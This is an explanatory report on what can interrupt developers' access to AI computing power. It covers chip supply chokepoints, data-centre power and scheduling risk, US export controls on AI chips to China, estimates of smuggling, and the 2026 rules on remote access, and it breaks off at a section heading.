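# How access to AI computing power is interrupted: export controls, power, equipment, permits, finance and war

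## What does access to AI compute depend on, and where can it fail?

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train AI models and run them for users. It comes from specialised chips that operators install by the thousand in data centres, along with cooling, networks and a very large supply of electricity. Hardly any developer controls all of this. Most rely on chip designers and factories, builders, utilities, permit offices, lenders, and companies that rent out finished machines. A failure at any of them can leave the developer with less compute than it planned for, or none. In this report, an interruption is any event that denies, delays, removes or redirects compute that a user expected to have.

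Compute is easier to withhold than the other inputs to AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons. Training is detectable because it needs physical plant that draws a lot of power. Advanced chips are excludable, meaning a government can restrict who gets them. Processing power is also quantifiable, while data and algorithms mostly are not. The physical equipment that makes compute easier to control also exposes it to accidents and queues, and a developer can't copy a substation to another continent as it can a trained model.

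### From the chip factory to the data centre

The chain begins with the design of AI accelerators, the processors that carry out the repetitive arithmetic of AI in parallel. NVIDIA is the leading designer, and AMD is its main competitor on the open market. The largest cloud companies also design chips for their own services, including Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026). A factory then makes the processor on a silicon wafer, other firms supply memory, and a packaging plant joins the two into a working part. Manufacturers mount these parts on boards and fit the boards into servers and racks. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), an accounting study of AI investment, finds that the chips are the most expensive item in an AI data centre.

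The middle of this chain depends on very few suppliers. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, Taiwan has 92% of leading-edge logic fabrication, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does roughly 90% of advanced packaging. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) share the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. One firm supplies about 86% of accelerators.

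New chip factories cannot relieve a shortage quickly, since each typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report nonetheless presents chip supply as a fairly minor concern, partly because a major AI company can keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of existing chips. It cites an estimate that a single company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at a given time. However, a company that grows this way can leave its competitors short of chips.

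Finished chips can be shipped to whichever site is ready for them, but the site is fixed in place and needs a building with cooling, and either a grid connection or its own generators. It also needs transformers, which change the voltage of the electricity, and switchgear, the breakers that route the current and cut it off during a fault. Local authorities have to grant permits for land, water and the exhaust of any generators. The project needs financing well before it has paying customers. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), an engineering paper on data-centre power, lists financing, land, power contracts and materials among the bottlenecks, and notes construction delays around the world.

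Different companies often control the things that AI compute depends on. The Information's *Desperation to Get Data Centers Online Is Reshaping Companies' Bargaining Power* describes a kind of matchmaking among firms that secure land and power, firms that build and operate data centers, lenders, and customers, in which no two contracts are quite the same.

### Owning, leasing and renting

Two groups of companies run most of the capacity that AI developers rent. Hyperscalers are the few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, that use much of their compute themselves and can pay for much of it with income from their other businesses. Neoclouds are newer companies that do little besides rent out AI chips and usually rely on borrowed money. CoreWeave is the largest, and Data Center Frontier's *The Evolution of the Neocloud* also lists Lambda Labs, Voltage Park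 and Crusoe. Nebius is another.

No supplier can take back chips that a developer owns. The developer still needs a building with power to run them, and it bears the loss when newer chips make the old ones uncompetitive.

When a company leases a data centre, the landlord provides the site, the building and the power, and the tenant typically arranges the chips. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus this way from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). A rough comparison on veda.ng, a personal website, puts such leases at 10 to 15 years and neocloud contracts at 3 to 5 years, about as long as the chips hold their value.

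Renting from a cloud provider is the quickest way for a developer to get computing power, because the chips are already installed and running, but it is also the route that depends most on the wording of a contract. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents two clusters, Colossus and Colossus II, from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month under a three-year agreement that runs to May 2029. According to the investment site inter.capital, either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so the agreement guarantees access for only about three months at a time.

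Companies that rent compute also have obligations to their suppliers. Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time. A renter in that position can lose compute because its supplier withdraws or because its own income doesn't cover the bill.

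Signing a contract for compute does not guarantee that the machines will run. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thought that Anthropic had more room for error than a smaller laboratory because it buys from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. But the analyst distinguished contracted capacity from capacity that has power and permits and is online. Much of the confusion about how much compute a company "has" comes from mixing up the two.

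### Four kinds of interruption

Failures along the chain reach the user in one of four forms:

- Refusal: the user may not have the compute at all. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a US export rule, an application to sell China a chip above a set performance limit meets a presumption of denial, so officials turn it down unless there is a special reason to grant it.
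- Delay: the compute arrives late. In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer of a New Mexico data centre a notice of force majeure (a claim that events outside a party's control excuse it from its obligations) over energy delays, as Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, reported.
- Loss of running capacity: machines that already work stop working, as they would if the only substation at a site burned out.
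- Redirection: the compute goes to another user. The same export rule allows case-by-case review of sales of less powerful chips to China only if the exporter certifies that they will delay no US customer's order, so in a shortage the US customer comes first.

An interruption can reduce the world's total compute or only move it from one company to another. If SpaceX ended its agreement with Anthropic in order to use Colossus itself, Anthropic would lose running capacity and SpaceX would gain it, but the world's total compute would not change. A fire at the same site would reduce the total. This difference matters a good deal when assessing how an interruption affects AI development as a whole.

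### Megawatts and total processing performance

Builders and utilities describe a data centre by its power in megawatts, because the power supply caps the number of chips that can run there. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Both units measure the rate at which electricity is used. *From Grid to Chip* puts the electricity consumption of the world's data centres at 416 terawatt-hours a year as of 2024, or an average draw of about 47 gigawatts. OpenAI's 10-gigawatt lease equals about a fifth of that.

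Announced megawatt figures need careful reading because they may cover the chips alone or the cooling as well, and may describe what runs today or what a developer hopes to finish in several years. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026) ties the value of megawatts to access to power, customer commitments, and financing.

For a single chip, US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP. The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

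TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why MacTOPS is multiplied by 2. The product is normally the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

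NVIDIA's current Rubin chip makes a convenient example. NVIDIA lists 35 petaFLOPS for training at 4 bits, which is 35,000 trillion operations per second:

TPP = 35,000 × 4 = 140,000

At 8 bits, the chip performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so the result is again 140,000. At 16 bits, it performs 4,000 trillion operations, which gives only 64,000. The higher figure, 140,000, is the one that counts.

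The same data sheet advertises 50 petaFLOPS at 4 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, but the rule counts only the "dense" figure, without sparsity. The difference can decide whether a sale is possible. For the older H200, NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits with sparsity, which would give a TPP of 31,664. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists a dense value of 1,979 trillion, which gives a TPP of 15,832. The limit for case-by-case review of exports to China is 21,000, and the H200 is below it only because sparsity does not count.

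The number of chips a site can power links its megawatts to its TPP. NVIDIA estimates that 100 megawatts can support 40,000 Rubin chips, which together provide 5.6 billion TPP. That is 2.5 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the site's other power use. NVIDIA's DGX B300 server, from the previous generation, has eight chips of 54,000 TPP each and draws about 14 kilowatts. Even if a 100-megawatt site used all its power for these servers and none for cooling, it would provide only about 3.1 billion TPP. A site's megawatts are therefore a poor guide to its compute unless one also knows which chips it uses.

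### Why faster chips may change nothing

A data centre opens when the last thing it needs is ready. Project planners use the term "critical path" for the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date. Suppose a developer starts four tasks on the same day and runs them in parallel. The durations below are invented for illustration, and real ones vary widely by place and supplier.

| Task | Duration (months) | Slack (months) | Opening month if this task alone took half as long |
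|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 9 | 39 | 48 |
| Building | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Transformer | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Grid connection | 48 | 0 | 30 |

The site opens in month 48 because the grid connection takes that long. If the chips came in one month instead of nine, the site would still open in month 48, and the chips would age in storage. Halving the time for the building or the transformer would not help either. Halving the time for the grid connection would bring the opening forward by 18 months rather than 24, because the transformer would then be the last thing ready.

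The slack also means that the chips could arrive three years later than planned without delaying this site. It would not help if the chips were refused outright. Across the industry, however, chip factories could well become the constraint if grid connections came through everywhere at once.

The critical path can be hard to identify in practice. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, says it should ideally be a continuous sequence of linked activities from today to the finish. GAO's *Common Barriers to a Valid Critical Path* describes an air-traffic system whose managers could produce a separate path for each release but not one for the whole programme. A data centre is prone to a similar problem because the utility, the builder and the chip supplier each keep their own schedule.

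### The odds of being on time

Durations are uncertain, and this makes matters worse than the table suggests. Take six requirements: chips, building, electrical equipment, grid connection, permits and financing. Suppose that each has a 90% chance of being ready by the date on which the project needs it, and that the six are independent of one another. The chance that all of them are on time is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

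or 53%. Every supplier can honestly promise that it will probably deliver on schedule, and the project as a whole is still close to a coin toss. For a 90% chance overall, each requirement would need to be about 98% reliable.

Planners call this effect merge bias. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of two tests that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is only 36%, and adding a third such test lowers it to 22%. In the schedule for one Coast Guard ship, 57 activities converged on a single delivery milestone that was already five days behind. GAO adds that slack reduces the effect. But chips lose value so quickly that it makes sense for a developer to have them arrive just before opening, which removes that slack.

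The weak point of the calculation is its assumption that delays are independent. Real delays share causes. A rise in interest rates can stall both the builder and the neocloud that was going to rent the building, and neighbours who object to a site may fight both its permits and its power line. Delays also cause one another. In New Mexico, late power led to a force majeure notice under the contract, and a lender counting on the tenant's rent has reason to worry about both the power and the contract.

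If each requirement keeps its 90% chance of being on time, shared causes of delay can raise both the chance that all six are on time and the chance that all six are late. The chance that all six are on time can lie anywhere between 40%, if no two delays ever coincide, and 90%, if they always do. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a shock that delays everything at once, and the remaining delays are independent. All six are then on time about 69% of the time, compared with 53% if all delays were independent. But the chance that all six are late rises from one in a million to at least one in twenty. The same shock can hit many sites together, so spreading orders over ten data centres protects a developer less than it would if delays at each site were independent.

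## How do export controls stop chips from being sold?

An export control makes a sale abroad depend on a government's permission. For AI chips, that government is usually the United States, where NVIDIA and AMD are based. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the licences. Without a required licence, the sale cannot legally go ahead, even if the buyer offers more money or agrees to wait.

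### From the data sheet to the licence

An exporter starts by checking the chip against the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of goods that have military as well as civilian uses. AI chips come under entry 3A090 and servers containing them under 4A090, so a controlled chip remains controlled inside a computer. Whether a chip comes under the entry depends on its total processing performance (TPP) and on a second measure:

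performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the processor. The entry covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers data-centre chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 if their density is at least 1.6, and those with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 if their density is at least 3.2. Without the density test, a supplier could sell small chips that each stay under the TPP limit, and the buyer could wire more of them together to make up the difference.

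NVIDIA designed its H20 chip to stay just outside these limits. The H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 2,368, and its die measures about 814 square millimetres:

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's performance density is below 3.2, the Commerce Department's threshold for chips with its total processing performance, so NVIDIA needed no licence when it began selling the chip in China in 2024. A version 2% faster would have needed one, because the density threshold falls to 1.6 once total processing performance reaches 2,400.

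The exporter then has to establish who is buying. The licence requirement covers China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. It also covers any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places, wherever it takes delivery. BIS and other departments review the licence application, and the outcome depends largely on whether the policy for that chip and buyer is to presume denial or to decide case by case.

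US law also covers chips that foreign factories make. TSMC makes NVIDIA's chips in Taiwan, and a chip could go from there to Shanghai without entering the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item falls under US export law if its maker used certain US technology or software to produce it, or made it in a plant whose essential equipment derives from them. All leading-edge factories depend on American tools, so in practice the rule covers every advanced AI chip that a Chinese company might order from TSMC.

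The obligation also applies when the chips are resold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that foreign resellers are liable under US law. NVIDIA and the server makers are liable for a resale only if they knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips. If a transaction has warning signs, the exporter must ask about them, and it cannot escape liability by avoiding the information.

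BIS can stop a sale without publishing a rule by notifying a company by letter that a named product now needs a licence for a named destination. The requirement applies as soon as the company receives the letter. NVIDIA received one on 26 August 2022 for its A100 and H100 chips, six weeks before any public rule covered them. Public rules can take effect almost as suddenly. The January 2026 rule on the H200 took effect the day it was published, because export-control law exempts BIS from the usual notice and comment period.

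### What a Chinese buyer could order from 2022 to 2025

The October 2022 rule controlled chips, such as the A100, that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes them as having roughly the arithmetic performance of the A100 and H100 but a slower connection to other chips. Chinese developers could therefore still buy chips about as powerful as before, and the slower connection mattered mostly when they linked thousands of them for a large training run.

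BIS closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the connection-speed test and added one for performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 additional countries. The H20 could still be sold. An H100 has almost seven times the TPP of an H20, but the H20 has fast memory. Memory speed matters a great deal when running a finished model, because the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters. The H20 was therefore poor for training but useful for serving users.

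In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere. It gave eighteen close allies broad exemptions and capped most other countries outside the embargoed group at 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and left the formal repeal for later. Buyers in countries such as India and Poland never had to apply for a licence under the rule, but they had to plan for that requirement for four months.

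NVIDIA could sell the H20 freely for little more than a year. On 9 April 2025 it received another letter, requiring a licence for the H20 and for any chip matching its memory or connection speed. NVIDIA had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It could not ship a further $2.5 billion, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July officials assured the company that they would grant licences, and in August the administration said it expected 15% of the revenue. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that officials approved the chip only in limited quantities. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying it, and NVIDIA's H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 came to about $50 million.

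### The H200 rule of January 2026

After a summit with President Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security turned this into a rule on 15 January 2026. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory) is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a new chip designed for China would not qualify.

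| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review |
| NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and its TPP limit is less than 1% above the MI325X's TPP. Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation after the H200, exceeds both limits. The B30A, a less powerful Blackwell chip proposed for the Chinese market, would still exceed the TPP limit. IFP estimates that it has more than 12 times the processing power of the H20, which would mean a TPP above 28,000.

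Meeting the two limits only makes an application eligible for review. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any US order or take factory capacity from chips for US users. In addition, the total TPP of a chip model shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of that model shipped to US customers since it went on sale. If NVIDIA had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau. US customers have largely moved to newer chips, so the cap for an older model like the H200 will probably rise very little.

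An independent, US-headquartered laboratory must test samples from every shipment, on US territory, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Every exporter using that laboratory then loses case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory, which could delay chips even when the buyer and seller have done nothing wrong.

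Under the remaining conditions, the customer has to show how it will prevent military users from accessing the chips, either physically or over the internet, and the exporter has to give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and five other countries. BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year.

The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States. An H200 shipped directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial, so chips sold under the easier policy must first pass through the United States. This route suits the testing requirement and lets the government collect money. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports a 25% tariff on the chips when they enter the United States. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government taxes the chips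 on import.

The rule is stricter on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries than on their parents. An internet company in Shenzhen can have its application for H200 chips considered on its merits, but a data centre it owns in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial for the same chip. Some exporters had doubted whether such subsidiaries needed a licence. The Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement to another part of the regulations, and when BIS declined to enforce that rule, it was unclear whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the requirement, which dates from November 2023, still applies to Chinese-owned companies everywhere. Until further notice, the guidance does not oblige legitimate data-centre operators to stop using or servicing chips they already have.

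### China's own restrictions, and the H200s that arrived

By 2026 a Chinese buyer needed approval from both the US and Chinese governments. By May the US had approved sales to 10 companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. China was slower, and in July its officials told several companies that they could buy limited quantities for training models. The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to rely on Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes China's reluctance to concern about depending on US technology.

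In August, Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that NVIDIA had sent its first H200s to China but was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from the country. In the quarter to 25 October, NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. In November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, announced that the shipments had stopped, but she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. NVIDIA again forecast zero revenue from these sales for the following quarter, but this is weak evidence because its August forecast of zero was $2.4 billion too low.

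NVIDIA has not published how many chips it delivered, but at $25,000 to $40,000 each, the $2.4 billion in revenue would represent roughly 60,000 to 96,000 chips. That is consistent with AsiaOne's report that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Both figures suggest that tens of thousands of chips were delivered, well below the number the US government was prepared to license.

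According to the same account, about 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's revenue, because if the $2.4 billion covered all of those chips, each would have cost $4,000, far too little for an H200. NVIDIA may not have recorded most of them as sales to China, other companies may own them, or the 600,000 figure, which comes from two unnamed people, may be too high. If the figure is right, hundreds of thousands of chips are held up because China, not the United States, has yet to approve them.

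Buyers have meanwhile turned to weaker products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the US limits, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. That is almost 15 times what NVIDIA earned from licensed Hopper chips in its autumn quarter. However, the orders may not all be delivered, and Beijing could restrict these cards too.

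### How much compute China has

Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, the compute that one H100 provides. An H200 counts as about one, because it has the same total processing performance (TPP) and only its memory is better. An H20 counts as about 0.15 by TPP, so a million H20s equal about 150,000 H200s on that measure.

Legal sales are the easiest part to estimate, but even those estimates are uncertain. ChinaTalk uses estimates with 90% confidence intervals from the research group Epoch AI, and finds the most uncertainty in the early years, when NVIDIA and AMD sold the same chips worldwide and nobody published China's share. The estimates become more certain once NVIDIA starts making models only for China, since nearly all A800, H800 and H20 chips went to Chinese buyers.

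For smuggled chips, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The starting point is a count of diverted or missing chips in indictments and investigative reporting, which comes to nearly 300,000. Epoch AI equates this count with about a quarter of the compute that China obtained from legal purchases and its own factories. The legal and domestic total must then be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and the median smuggling estimate would make up roughly a third of everything China has:

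660,000 ÷ (1,200,000 + 660,000) ≈ 35%

The share could be as low as 19% or as high as 57% using the other end points of the range. The bottom of the range includes roughly the documented cases alone. Everything above it depends on what fraction of smuggling goes undetected, which no one can observe directly. The median implies that investigators and journalists have found somewhat less than half of all the smuggling, and the top implies that they have found less than a fifth.

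An earlier estimate has the same weakness. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases. CNAS (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, these chips would make up 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year, but the estimates of that share range from 1% to 40%.

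Customs data can help estimate smuggling without starting from known cases. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 80,000 chips. Two countries' trade records often differ for innocent reasons, such as classifying goods differently, and this comparison covers only one of China's trading partners. It supports the view that smuggling is substantial but does not narrow the range of estimates much.

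China produces fewer AI chips than the publicity suggests. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a reported target of 400,000 units for Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C in 2025. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Analysts generally compare the 910C to the H100, and the 910B is weaker, so even if Huawei had met its target, it would have made fewer than 400,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI adds that defects are common and that the supply is spread over many developers, which makes it hard for any one of them to assemble a large training cluster.

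If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong exist and Beijing lets them in, they would add about as much compute as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Beijing's decision could therefore matter as much as several years of US enforcement.

### Checking where chips are

BIS has little capacity to follow chips after they leave. The administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 fiscal year, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would close the gap between its duties and its resources. They therefore look for methods that could be working within about a year and that exporters or independent auditors could carry out. BIS would have to accredit such auditors, and no system for doing so exists yet. Their ratings for six of the ten methods are:

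| Method | Rated effectiveness | Intrusion on the data centre | In use today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Low | None | Yes |
| Stricter checks on customers before sale | Medium | None | Yes |
| Video inspection | Medium | Some, during set-up | Yes |
| On-site inspection | High | High | Yes |
| Asking for randomly chosen chips back at short notice | High | Some | No |
| Measuring response delay | High | None | No |

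The delay method works because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a built-in key. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply comes back after 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip can be no more than 500 kilometres from the server. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is but never nearer, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is where its owner claims.

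A chip in a crate cannot respond to delay measurements, so this method would miss diversion during shipping and storage. On-site inspection is the best remedy for that, but it takes a lot of staff. Avellar and Grunewald propose taking delay measurements continuously and sending inspectors where something looks wrong. These methods only detect violations. Recovering the chips or prosecuting the reseller would usually require another government's help.

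### Do the controls hold back Chinese AI or build up Chinese chipmaking?

Supporters of the controls argue that Chinese developers have less compute than they would otherwise buy. Prices are the best evidence for this. At the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. Companies rarely pay triple for an old chip when they have an adequate substitute. Servers with Blackwell chips, which the US does not license for China, cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices come from one person in the trade, but the orders for millions of weaker graphics cards also suggest that developers are short of compute.

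Opponents of the controls argue that refusing to sell chips to Chinese customers sends them to Chinese suppliers. NVIDIA had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, according to Epoch AI. Customers that have built their software on NVIDIA's chips have little reason to switch until unreliable supply gives them a strong one. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to 50%. Huang has a commercial interest in looser rules, but the mechanism is still plausible. Chinese laboratories have also kept releasing strong models while the controls have been in place.

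How a ban on American chips affects Huawei depends on what limits Huawei's output. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, a ban on NVIDIA's chips brings it no extra sales in the near term, and letting H200s into China would not reduce Huawei's sales. Its production then depends on access to chipmaking equipment and memory, which the United States also restricts. If demand is the limit, perhaps because developers dislike Huawei's software, a ban on American chips helps Huawei directly by leaving those developers no alternative.

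The shortage suggests that supply is the limit for now. In the long run demand matters more, because revenue pays for new factories and a chip's software improves as more people use it. The Chinese government seems to take that longer view. It has held back imports of a chip that Chinese companies badly want, and has steered their inference work to domestic processors.

Beijing declined most of the H200 chips that Washington offered, which weakens the argument that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Advocates of sales can answer that the controls themselves caused the refusal, because the H20 episode taught Chinese officials how quickly American supply can disappear. But China was subsidising its chip industry years before October 2022, so some of this would have happened anyway. The evidence that the controls have reduced the compute available in China is fairly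 strong. The evidence that they have sped up Chinese chipmaking is clearer for policy and purchasing than for output.

A separate dispute is about how sales to China would affect other buyers. IFP argues that as long as factories cannot meet world demand, each chip sold to China is one fewer for customers in the United States and elsewhere. It also warns that B30A sales would let Chinese laboratories build supercomputers as powerful as American ones at a similar cost. Under the January rule, the exporter promises that its sales to China will not disrupt any US order. Buyers in Europe or India have no such promise, so they would be the ones to wait in a shortage.

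### The chip provisions in the 2026 defence bill

Each of these policies came from the executive branch, which can reverse them as quickly as it made them. Congress is now trying to fix part of the policy in law. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) identifies three export-control measures in it:

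- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act covers the tracking of exported chips, and would place new duties on the companies that sell them.
- The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

The bills had been under discussion for months and gained support after a Senate hearing in early December, where lawmakers questioned Huang about the diversion of NVIDIA's chips to China. The year before, NVIDIA had successfully lobbied, with White House backing, to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill.

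As of 9 December the measures were not yet law. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within days. They cite Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who said the MATCH Act was softer than its original version but would still stop exports of several advanced tools that China can buy today. McGuire also said the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

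For a Chinese company hoping to buy Blackwell chips, passage would change little at first, because BIS already presumes it will deny export licenses for them. But for 18 months the administration could not relax that policy by rule, as it did for the H200 in January. The equipment provisions could matter more in the long run, since they would limit the chips China can make for itself.

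## Can a government cut off chips that are rented from abroad?

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not legally buy Blackwell chips could rent them in Malaysia. The chips stayed in another company's data centre, and the developer used them over the internet. The United States has now restricted these rentals. It cannot switch off a machine in Johor, but its owner usually wants to keep receiving American chips, which gives Washington a good deal of leverage.

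### Why renting stayed legal

Export controls mostly deal with things that cross a border. In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. Shipping a server abroad or offering software for download there was an export, but letting a foreign customer run programs on a server was not, provided that the customer received no controlled code or technology.

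A Chinese-owned company needed a licence for advanced chips even in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent did not. The Malaysian company could therefore buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese developer without anyone needing permission. Renting also let the developer avoid China's own import approvals, which have held up the H200.

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter article *AI*, relays a Wall Street Journal investigation reporting that giant data centres in Malaysia, from Johor to Senawang, had become a key source of NVIDIA compute for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that the US government largely chose this system, and for good reasons. One advantage is that it can still interrupt the supply of chips to Malaysia, whereas it cannot control chips already in China.

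Renting was legal only if the chips stayed where they were. Megaspeed, a cloud operator in Singapore, is the best-known disputed case. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and NVIDIA, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. Sending them there would be smuggling, which was illegal long before the new rule. The case became a political scandal when Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive on 12 November over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. NVIDIA's board reinstated him eleven days later.

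On 24 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and several affiliates to its Entity List, a register of companies that need a licence to buy sensitive American products. Deutscher (2026), in *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions*, reports that the department left out its usual clause based on the foreign direct product rule. Megaspeed now needs a licence for NVIDIA's latest chips, but it can apparently still buy lower-end graphics cards and high-bandwidth memory, which most companies on the list cannot.

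### When the new rule applies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted renting through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) came into force on 19 November 2026, the day it was published. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

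| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | New shipments and new uses need a licence |
| 21 December 2026 | Grace period ends for qualifying shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comment period closes |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already served large Chinese customers must have a licence |

The 90-day compliance period applies only to data centres that were already supplying significant compute to Chinese companies, or to others the rule covers, before the rule was published. Some news reports implied that it applies to every seller. Operators must obtain a licence within the 90 days, not just apply for one, so they could miss the deadline because officials are slow. Those that carry on without a licence will "face future export restrictions", so the main threat to existing suppliers is that they will be unable to buy more chips.

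### The end-use control

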